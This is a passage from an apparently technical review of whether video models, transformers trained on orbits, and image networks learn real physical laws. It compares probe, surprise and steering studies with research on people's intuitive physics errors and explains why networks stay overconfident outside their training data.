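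From a single frame, only Wan reproduced the effect, and only with three of four seeds. HunyuanVideo's lamp stayed frozen in every release from 60°, although the model swung it properly when given two seconds of footage. A single frame shows the lamp's position but not its speed, so the model has to infer that the lamp starts from rest in a position new to it, and most of the models could not. A model that can reproduce the law can therefore still generate a wrong clip if it gets the starting state wrong. Brief events were a separate weakness. When the researchers trained Wan on a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the block in its videos lost less than a third of the correct amount of speed at each impact.

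The generators followed the shaking of the ceiling well. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped it midway, Wan's lamp responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases. A stated length had much less influence. All six models were given a length of 1.134 metres for every lamp, whatever its length in the picture, but the lamps still swung at close to the rate implied by the picture. The stated and pictured lengths had never conflicted in the training videos, so training gave the models no basis for learning which one to follow.

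## Accurate predictions without the law behind them

A model that predicts motion accurately may have learned the rule that produces the data, or only a pattern that gives the same answers in familiar cases. In the 17th century, for example, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which also applies to tides and falling objects that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

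### From orbits to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network could make the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planets never move.

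The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a sun of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *G* is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the model the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers looked for the law that the predictions implied. They fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 systems of one sun and one planet, and tested it on 1,000 others. They then ran symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data, on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance.

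The search itself worked, since it returned Newton's law for all five samples when the researchers ran it on the predictions of a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That is probably too strong, because one fine-tuned model made all the predictions and the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the predictions well, but either way there is no sign of Newton's law.

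A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so asking a model to predict the force from the planet's positions could be unfair. To address this, the researchers included two points from each test system in the training data. The masses stay constant within a system, so the model then had to work out only the effect of distance. The researchers also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each mass affects both paths. The formula they recovered from this model, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, was also wrong.

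Vafa and colleagues note that a different kind of network had already recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail on force for some reason specific to force, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test of a model's inductive bias, its tendency to fill the gaps in limited data in one way rather than another. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future is determined by its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn new quantities that depend on the state.

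They call the test an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read a model's activations. It retrains the model and examines the predictions that result:

1. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different linear function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
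4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the predictions are across the copies.
5. Repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input.
6. Group the pairs by how similar the oracle's predictions are, and average the model's similarity in each group.

If *m*ₖ is the copy trained on dataset *k*, the similarity in step 4 is

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\bigl(m_k(x_i)-m_k(x_j)\bigr)^2$$

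so 0 means identical predictions and large negative numbers mean very different ones. If the model generalizes as the oracle does, a plot of its similarity against the oracle's follows a 45-degree line.

The test checks only whether the model treats two inputs alike when their states are alike. For example, weekly and six-monthly recordings of the same planet produce very different sequences, but if both end in the same state, the model should make the same prediction for both. The test doesn't mark predictions as right or wrong, because many different functions fit 100 examples.

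The transformer's results were far from the line. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The same researchers found a possible explanation in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks almost always predicted a legal next move. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. It had kept enough information to predict a legal move but not enough to recover the whole board. The orbit model may likewise have kept only what it needed to predict the next position, though the researchers did not test this.

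The researchers also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions along an orbit and ten force values, with no hint that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training text. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

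None of these experiments measured confidence. The fine-tuned transformer gave each force as a single number with no probability attached.

### A transformer that encodes force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem, and made three changes. They used a simpler case with one planet, a fixed sun that always had the same mass, and 100 positions per orbit.

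Liu and colleagues first changed how the coordinates were represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so the transformer initially had no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned the order of the bins. The best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A model needs accurate positions to calculate distance, and distance to calculate force. Using far fewer bins helps, but Liu and colleagues instead gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start.

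Using ordinary numbers for positions creates another problem. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so small errors accumulate. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct these errors. With the right amount of noise, the model predicted orbits better than the best model that used bins, whatever the size of the training set.

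The third change was a shorter memory. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newtonian motion approximately follows

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration, which depends on the force. The next position depends on the last two and on nothing earlier. A standard transformer can use a much longer history, so Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the model received. They then used linear probes to look for force and for the geometry of the ellipse.

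| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Error over long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

With a long memory, the model seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler would have. It encoded the force when its memory was short.

This reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to encode force without anyone building in the law of gravity, so the failure that Vafa and colleagues found is not inevitable for this kind of network. But the reply also supports their main point. The model that encoded ellipses made the better long-range forecasts, so choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have meant choosing the one that encoded force less well.

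The figure of 0.999 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration as a simple sum of three positions:

$$\mathbf{a}_t \approx \frac{\mathbf{r}_{t+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{r}_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

If a model's activations contain its prediction and the last two positions, a linear probe can calculate the acceleration from them, even if the model never used force to make the prediction. Accurate prediction does not guarantee a high probe score, since the long-memory model predicted better than the short-memory model and scored only about 0.9. But the probe alone cannot show that the short-memory model uses force to make its predictions. Retraining that model on new tasks, as the inductive bias probe does, would be a stronger test.

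A model that computes force should handle some situations where a model that fits ellipses fails. If a passing star knocked a planet off course, the planet's older positions would lie on the wrong ellipse, but its last two positions would still be enough to predict where it goes next. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning the mechanism lets a model generalize far outside its training data. They call this speculation, and their orbit experiments do not test it.

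### Surprise at impossible events

A short list of numbers cannot fully describe the state of everyday video, so researchers cannot easily build an oracle for it. Many have instead used violation-of-expectation tests, especially on V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA's encoder turns video into an internal representation, and a second network predicts the representation of the hidden parts rather than their pixels.

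Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured V-JEPA's surprise as the distance between its predicted representation of the upcoming frames and the actual one. On IntPhys, which pairs possible clips with impossible ones, the impossible clip produced more surprise in 98% of pairs. The figures were 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which also use paired clips. Guessing would give 50%, and untrained networks did little better. V-JEPA had trained on ordinary videos of people's activities, with no clips from any of the tests.

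The results varied widely between physical properties. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98% on support and 75% on gravity in GRASP, but showed no significant gain over untrained networks on solidity, collisions or colour constancy. It also showed no significant gain on gravity in InfLevel, so success with a property on one test does not guarantee success on another. The researchers suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos. V-JEPA also processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

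*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change direction; otherwise, it should roll straight on. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model cannot pass by reacting to the motion alone.

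| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

The models' scores are the best from several runs with different settings, so they may slightly overstate the models' ability. The longer gaps in visibility are a more likely cause of the drop than the realistic images, because V-JEPA has a short memory. V-JEPA scored 52% on the easiest scenes, which have simple surroundings and brightly coloured shapes, and 57% on the most realistic ones. The easy set is small, so that difference means little, but V-JEPA should have done much better on the easy scenes if realism were the main problem.

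These scores depend only on which clip produced more surprise, so they do not show whether V-JEPA's surprise was nearly equal for the two clips or much greater for the possible one.

Even the 98% may not reflect much physical reasoning. An object that suddenly jumps breaks a physical law, but it also breaks the usual patterns of motion in an image, and a model could be detecting either. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, separated these explanations by transforming the clips. Mirroring a clip from left to right leaves its physics intact, while turning it upside down or playing it backwards can violate gravity or momentum. All three changes preserve the basic statistics of the motion.

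On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise correctly rose for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones. On IntPhys, the test that gave V-JEPA its best result, surprise rose only for mirrored clips, the opposite of the correct pattern. The source is a conference abstract that gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Reading physics from a model's activations

A model's activations may contain information that its surprise doesn't reflect, so several groups have trained probes on activations to tell possible clips from impossible ones. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) did this at every layer of V-JEPA 2. Probe accuracy on IntPhys was near chance in the early layers, rose to about 85% to 95% roughly a third of the way through the model, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The final layer therefore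 did not preserve all the information that a probe could find earlier.

In the same study, probes could read a ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction only from the depth where plausibility also became readable. A physics engine would use direction to judge whether a movement was possible, but in V-JEPA 2 the parts of the activations that encode direction and plausibility barely overlapped. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model represents physics separately for different tasks instead of reusing one set of physical quantities.

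Video generators also contain such information. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three generators backwards, from a real clip to noise, and trained linear probes on the activations along the way. Over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes averaged 81% across all layers for a small version of Wan, compared with 71% for one version of V-JEPA 2. The early layers contain little of this information and lower these averages; Wan's best layer reached 89%. Probes could also read a ball's starting speed in clips from Kang and colleagues' simulator, with an R² of 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the other two generators.

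On IntPhys 2, though, the probes scored only about 55% to 68% for both generators and V-JEPA models. Much of the information that helps the probes on the simpler test evidently does not help them on the harder one.

Esmati and colleagues argue that the generators construct this information themselves, because a linear probe performed at chance on the compressed video that the generators receive as input. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows that the input already contains the information, but not in a form that a linear probe can use directly. Ghorbani calculated how much each small area of Wan's compressed video changed from one frame to the next, and a linear readout of those changes picked the impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs. The result also supports the suspicion of Hu and colleagues, since a measure of frame-to-frame change,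 with no physics in it, can solve much of IntPhys.

The choice of probe also matters. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe, a small neural network and a stronger probe that can follow changes over time. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, which a random ranking achieves one time in six. On MVP, a set of paired clips, they required correct classification of both clips in a pair, which guessing achieves one time in four.

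| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, strongest probe | MVP, linear | MVP, strongest probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48% | 65% | 48% | 95% |
| VideoMAE | 31% | 74% | 36% | 92% |
| LTX-Video | 50% | 48% | 50% | 83% |

VideoMAE seems to contain the least information about IntPhys 2 when measured with a linear probe, but the most when measured with the strongest probe. There were only 51 test scenes, so small differences are unreliable, but this reversal is large.

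Punzo and colleagues checked whether the strongest probe had simply exploited the format of the tests. When they trained it on shuffled labels, its scores fell to around chance or below. But V-JEPA 2.1 kept its full score on IntPhys 2 with the frames in random order, which suggests that some of the cues don't depend on the order of events.

### Decodable information and used information

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can extract from it. One vision-language model often misjudged the stability of towers, even though a probe could read it from the model's activations. The probe also learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model.

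Nearly all the MVP pairs in Punzo and colleagues' test came from GRASP and InfLevel, where V-JEPA's surprise picked out the impossible clip in only 66% and 62% of pairs. The strongest probe got 95% of the MVP pairs right by a stricter standard, but it had trained on about 3,000 labelled pairs, while V-JEPA had trained on none. The information needed to tell the clips apart was available, but the model's predictions did not fully use it.

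Causal tests check whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them and observing the effect. One method is steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a linear probe at one layer of VideoMAE and added the probe's own direction to the activations there. The probability of "impossible" went to 1 with a push one way and to 0 with a push the other way.

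That result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A linear probe calculates a score **w** · **f** + *b* from the activations **f**, where **w** and *b* are its weights. If **v** is the direction of **w**, with length 1, then adding α**v** gives

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{f}+\alpha\mathbf{v})+b = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}+b)+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$$

so a large enough α will always change the probe's answer, whether or not the rest of the model uses that direction. Alam also found that changes at later layers had no effect, but the probe reads an earlier layer, which those changes cannot reach. Pushing at earlier layers did alter the reading, so the change survives some of the model's processing. It still does not show an effect on anything VideoMAE predicts.

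A better test would change the activations, measure the effect on something the model calculates afterwards, such as its prediction of the next frames, and compare that effect with that of a random change of the same size. If steering failed, the result would still be hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues found that changing the encoded direction of motion took coordinated changes in dozens of dimensions, so changing the activations along a single direction could miss information that the model uses.

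Joseph and colleagues also suppressed the local processing of certain components in the middle layers. Performance on physics and on the order of events fell sharply, while classification of still images hardly changed. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of a generator at a time and used their probes to score the resulting clips. In Wan, noise in the early layers reduced plausibility most, although the probes worked best on the later middle layers. The layer where a probe works best is therefore not necessarily the one that matters most for the output.

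### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A generated clip can have the wrong physics for two reasons. The model may never have learned the relevant rule, in which case it needs new training data or a different design, as in the orbit experiments. Or it may contain the information but fail to use it in the output, in which case a little training may be enough to fix the problem. The generator whose balls fell much faster after training on only 100 clips may be a case of the second kind.

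A probe that outperforms the finished clip is weak evidence of unused knowledge. At every step, a diffusion model estimates its finished output from its activations and the noisy input, and this estimate may contain the same physical information in a form that is harder to extract. Ghorbani tested this with generators of human movement, whose estimates are body positions that he could measure exactly. He trained one readout on the estimate alone and another on the estimate and a layer's activations together, and tuned both with equal care.

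For balance and for whether the body was in the air, adding the activations improved the score by at most 0.01, so they held almost no information that the estimate lacked. The clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls. A fifth of the way through generation, adding the activations of one model, MDM, raised the R² by about 0.08. The advantage faded in later steps, as the estimate came to contain the same information.

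## How people's physical judgments fail

People also misjudge physical scenes, and nearly everyone makes some of the same errors. Human judgment, errors included, is a more realistic standard for learned models than perfect physics.

### Noisy mental simulation

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people predict events with an "intuitive physics engine", roughly like the software that moves objects in a video game. The engine starts from an estimate of where the objects are and steps the scene forward in time. People can't see exact positions or rule out a small knock, so the engine runs several simulations with slightly different positions and forces, then combines the results.

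If someone runs ten such simulations of a tower and it falls in seven, they judge it 70% likely to fall. The researchers' model used a finer measure, the average share of blocks that fell.

The two leaning towers of four cubes described earlier, one that stands and one that leans further and falls, show how noise affects the answer. The noise that best fitted people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.2 times the length of a block's shorter side. With random shifts of that size along the direction of the lean, and no knock, the first tower falls in about 55% of simulations and the second in about 85%. A person reasoning this way would slightly favour the wrong answer for the first tower and be fairly sure of the right one for the second.

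In the main experiment, 13 people rated how likely 60 towers of ten blocks were to fall, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the noisy simulations but only 0.64 with exact ones. Converted to yes-or-no answers, the ratings were right 66% of the time. With the same noise settings, the model's predictions of which way a tower would fall were within 45° of people's for 89% of the towers.

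### People and networks on the same towers

Zhang and colleagues compared how well people, noisy simulation and image-classifying networks judged whether four-block towers would fall. Half of the towers stood. People judged 92.9% of the falling towers correctly but only 38.0% of the standing ones, or 65.5% overall. The simulation had the same imbalance, at 99.0% and 40.7%. Networks trained on 200,000 pictures scored 90% to 95% overall and did about equally well on both kinds of tower.

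After training on about 1,000 pictures, the networks matched people's overall accuracy but did not share the human tendency to expect a fall. That tendency was strongest for stable towers that looked precarious. People consistently predicted that the most precarious-looking ones would fall, while LeNet, a small network, correctly judged 93% of them stable. When networks are misled, they can err in both directions. The network that Fuchs and colleagues trained only on easy towers judged some stable towers unstable and some unstable towers stable.

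The simulation's answers correlated more strongly with people's than the fully trained LeNet's did. The comparison favored the simulation, because the researchers had chosen its noise levels to match people, whereas the networks had learned from true outcomes. A LeNet trained on only 1,000 pictures also gave answers more like people's than the fully trained one did.

The researchers then changed the number of blocks without retraining the networks.

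| | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% |
| Noisy simulation | 72.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| LeNet | 50.5% | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| AlexNet, pretrained on photographs | 51.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

People did better with fewer blocks, as expected if each extra block adds uncertainty. The networks fell to chance on the easiest towers but still beat people on towers of five blocks. Unlike the networks' accuracy, people's accuracy changed gradually and in a predictable direction.

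### Mistaken beliefs about motion

A ball that rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table continues in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. Many people expect it to keep curving, an error that McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) described in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, asked college students and children aged 4 to 12 to draw the path. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the students, but school-aged children were more likely to draw a wrong path, so the error does not steadily decline as people gain experience.

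An object dropped from something moving keeps its forward speed as it falls, but in 1983 McCloskey and two other psychologists documented the belief that it falls straight down. If someone walking at 1.5 metres per second drops a ball from a height of 1 metre, the ball falls for about 0.45 seconds and lands about 0.7 metres ahead of where it was released. The walker covers the same distance in that time, so the ball lands beside them.

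### Rating two events as likelier than one

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found that people's physical judgments often break this rule, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Sixty people watched short clips in which a sphere dropped towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards it. On average, they gave the sphere a 37.4% chance of ending up on the grass, but a 44.7% chance of being hit by the cannonball and then ending up on the grass.

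The gap was about the same, 7.2 points, when 180 more people each answered one of three wordings of the question. It ranged from 3.7 to 10.1 points in three other kinds of scene. One was a still picture of a tower containing a block of unknown weight. People gave the tower a 40.0% chance of standing, but a 44.8% chance that the block was heavy and the tower would stand. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found some set-ups that did not seem to produce the error.

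These results are a problem for the simulation account. If the cannonball hits the sphere and the sphere lands on the grass in four simulations out of ten, then the sphere lands on the grass in at least four. Counting outcomes can therefore never make the combination more likely than the landing alone.

### How sure people are when they are wrong

In the clearest sign of a confident human error, people rated a delicately balanced tower among the least stable that Battaglia and colleagues tested, although it would have stood. The simulation account predicts this error because almost any small shift brings such a tower down. Nearly all the simulations therefore end with the tower falling, which gives the person no reason to doubt the wrong answer.

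People make some other errors with less confidence. Their conjunction ratings were near the middle of the scale, so these judgments were inconsistent but not confident. A drawing of a curved path doesn't show how sure the person was.

Some evidence suggests that people are less certain about harder scenes. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, describe an experiment in which people predicted whether a ball would go through a hole. They took longer when the probability under the simulation model was near 50%. The response times suggested that people ran an average of two to four simulations per decision, close to the three to seven that Battaglia and colleagues had estimated for towers.

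Such small samples could also produce false certainty. If each simulation has a 70% chance of ending in a fall, three simulations will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). A person who relied only on that agreement would then feel certain of the outcome, when they should be 70% confident of a fall.

Different people also tend to make the same mistakes. Wang, Jedoui and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics*, asked 350 people whether one object would touch a marked area in seven kinds of scene, such as falling dominoes and rolling objects. Participants were right 81% of the time. Two random halves of the participants agreed closely about which scenes would lead to contact (reliability 0.94). Most of the errors were therefore probably not careless slips, but this agreement doesn't measure how confident any one person was.

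### The dispute over simulation

Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, accept that people sometimes simulate, but argue that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning. Many judgments do not need it. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later, still locked, the owner knows that a shirt packed in it is still there. The owner cannot simulate the suitcase's journey without knowing what happened to it, but only needs to know that things stay inside closed containers.

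Their second objection is that people make large, systematic errors, such as basic mistakes about balance beams. A beam can be built from the same blocks as a tower and obeys the same laws, so noise in perception does not explain why an engine that handles towers should fail on beams. They also object that the experiments favour tidy block towers over everyday cases such as stacks of dishes and loaded branches.

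Other experiments challenge the idea that people predict what will happen in a scene by simulating all its objects together, moment by moment. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people routinely lose track of objects and often reverse the order of events in their predictions.

Defenders of simulation reply that people may simulate only part of a scene. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, applied this idea to the cannonball. A question about the sphere alone does not mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out. Let *p* be the chance that they include it, *h* the chance that it hits the sphere, *a* the chance of the sphere landing on the grass after a hit, and *b* the chance without one. Then

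$$P(\text{grass}) = p\,[ha + (1-h)b] + (1-p)\,b, \qquad P(\text{hit and grass}) = ha$$

If the sphere starts directly above the hole, *b* is about 0. With *h* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.9, the combined event gets a probability of 72%. The best-fitting value of *p*, 0.87, gives the single event only 63%.

Across 15 scenes, the gaps this model predicted correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. In the four scenes most like the original experiment, people rated the combination 9 points higher, but across all 15 they rated it 5.9 points lower. The model therefore predicts well where the error occurs. However, it took people's own estimates of *h*, *a* and *b* as inputs, and people made the error in some scenes where the model predicted little or none. Bass and colleagues tested only the cannonball scenes, so the tower with the block of unknown weight remains unexplained.

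A different reply is that the worst errors come from the way researchers ask. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave students three tasks about a ball swinging on a cord, in which they placed a bucket to catch the ball after the cord was cut, chose when to cut the cord so that the ball fell into a fixed bucket, and drew the ball's path on paper. Where they placed the bucket and when they cut the cord were consistent with Newton's laws plus some uncertainty, but their drawings were often wrong. In a second experiment, watching the pendulum move helped people judge the ball's speed, but there was no evidence that they then drew its path using more accurate principles.

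Smith, Hamrick and colleagues conclude from their pendulum results that diagrams and requests for explanations may call on a separate, more abstract kind of reasoning. Davis and colleagues cite the same results as evidence against the theory that people simulate physical events. If people simulate when catching but not when drawing, the theory's defenders need to specify in advance which tasks lead people to simulate. Otherwise they can attribute any failure to the other kind of reasoning.

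The study by Wang and colleagues partly meets this demand. They fitted the noise in one simulator to six kinds of scene and used it to predict people's answers in the seventh. The average correlation was 0.87, the same as when they fitted the noise to all seven. Learned models and simple features of the scene predicted people's answers less well, especially in held-out kinds of scene. But all seven kinds of scene involved solid objects and predictions a few seconds ahead, where even Davis and colleagues expect simulation to work. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* also points out that general enough rules might be similarly flexible without simulation.

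### Where the comparison with models is fair

A person and a network judging the same picture of a tower have the same information about that tower but very different prior experience. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks only on four-block towers, so three-block towers were out-of-distribution. Adults have been stacking and dropping things since childhood. In the experiment by Battaglia and colleagues, neither practice nor feedback improved people's judgments, which suggests that people relied mostly on knowledge they already had.

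A gyroscope is a better test of people's physical judgment outside their experience. Davis and colleagues note that people without training cannot predict its behaviour accurately and can hardly believe it even when they see it. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues acknowledge that the mental physics engine may be inaccurate about principles that people rarely encounter.

People may make some physical judgments by generalizing from remembered cases. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues report that a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions was enough to match human performance at judging which of two colliding objects is heavier. They doubt that memory alone could explain judgments about towers, because there are so many possible arrangements.

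The accuracy of people's physical judgments also depends on the form of the answer. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* cites evidence that people time their muscles accurately when catching balls of different masses dropped from different heights. A vision-language model that has to describe an outcome in words is doing something closer to explaining than catching, so its scores are best compared with those of people who answer the same question in words.

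People can make poor physical judgments even when they are acting. Davis and colleagues quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced diver who jumped into a harbour carrying three people's weight belts and immediately sank. She knew her own belt was adjusted to leave her only just buoyant, but did not apply that knowledge until she was in the water.

Published human averages also leave out many careless answers. Zhang and colleagues accepted responses only from people who had judged four easy towers correctly, and Ludwin-Peery and colleagues excluded anyone who misjudged near-certain events. Model scores are not always filtered this way. In the cube-moving tests by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, for example, answers in the wrong format lowered the models' scores.

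## Why confidence stays high when the answer is wrong

A network usually calculates its answer and its confidence from the same internal features. One misleading feature can therefore make the answer wrong and the confidence high.

### Distance from the decision boundary

Imagine a very simple network that takes one measurement of a tower: the distance *x* from the base block's centre to the centre of the block above it, in block widths. It gives the probability of a fall as

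$$P(\text{falls}) = \text{sigmoid}\bigl(10(x-0.5)\bigr), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid is the two-answer version of softmax. The network's decision boundary, where both answers get 50%, is at 0.5, the edge of the base block. At an overhang of 0.6 the network gives a 73% chance of a fall, and at 0.9 it gives 98%. A tower of two equal blocks falls in both cases.

Now suppose someone places a counterweight with the mass of five blocks on top of the overhanging block, centred 0.41 from the base block's centre. The centre of mass of everything above the base is then at

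$$\frac{0.9 + 5 \times 0.41}{6} \approx 0.492$$

which is just inside the edge, so the tower stands. The network still gives a 98% chance of a fall, because the counterweight does not enter its calculation.

The 98% measures how far the tower is from the network's decision boundary. It does not depend on whether the training data contained similar towers. If the training overhangs had stopped at 0.7, the network would be more confident of a fall at 0.9 than at any overhang in its training data.

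Larger networks use many features, but they can still fail to distinguish two scenes. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* that transformers tend to be overconfident because standard attention, the operation that combines the parts of an input, barely preserves the distance between inputs. A counterweighted tower could then have nearly the same internal features as an ordinary overhanging one.

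### Straight lines beyond the training data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region its outputs change at constant rates. An input that moves far enough in any direction enters a region that continues forever in that direction. If the output for one class grows faster than the others there, the gap keeps widening and the softmax probability for that class approaches 100%.

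Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens for almost every direction. If *f*ₖ is the output for class *k*, then for almost any input **x** there is a class *k* for which

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha\mathbf{x})}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha\mathbf{x})}} = 1$$

The proof requires that no two classes have outputs with identical slopes in a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs of towers. It applies more naturally to networks that take distances or speeds as numbers. For example, the one-measurement network would assign a 99.99997% probability to a fall at an overhang of two block widths, whatever else was on the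 tower.

The same paper shows that this behaviour depends on the network's design. A radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on how close an input is to stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from those examples.

Later designs often include layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size for each input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) points out that this keeps the outputs within bounds, so confidence no longer has to approach 100%. Batch normalization, an older method, does not guarantee this. Transformers normally contain layer normalization or a close variant, so the 2018 theorem does not apply to most current language models. But bounded outputs can still produce very high confidence,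 since a gap of 10 between the outputs for two classes is enough for 99.995%.

Networks that predict a quantity also tend to make predictions that follow a straight line outside the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curves and found that a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in their predictions just outside that range. Their proof that predictions become linear covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks trained to reduce squared error, but networks of other widths and depths did the same in their experiments.

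Suppose such a network has learned how far an object falls in *t* seconds, 4.9*t*² metres, from falls of up to 1 second. At 1 second the object has fallen 4.9 metres and is moving at 9.8 metres per second. The network extrapolates in a straight line, as if the object stopped accelerating at that point, so it predicts 4.9 + 2 × 9.8 = 24.5 metres at 3 seconds. The true distance is 44.1 metres. The network gives its wrong answer as a single number, just as it gives its accurate answers for short falls.

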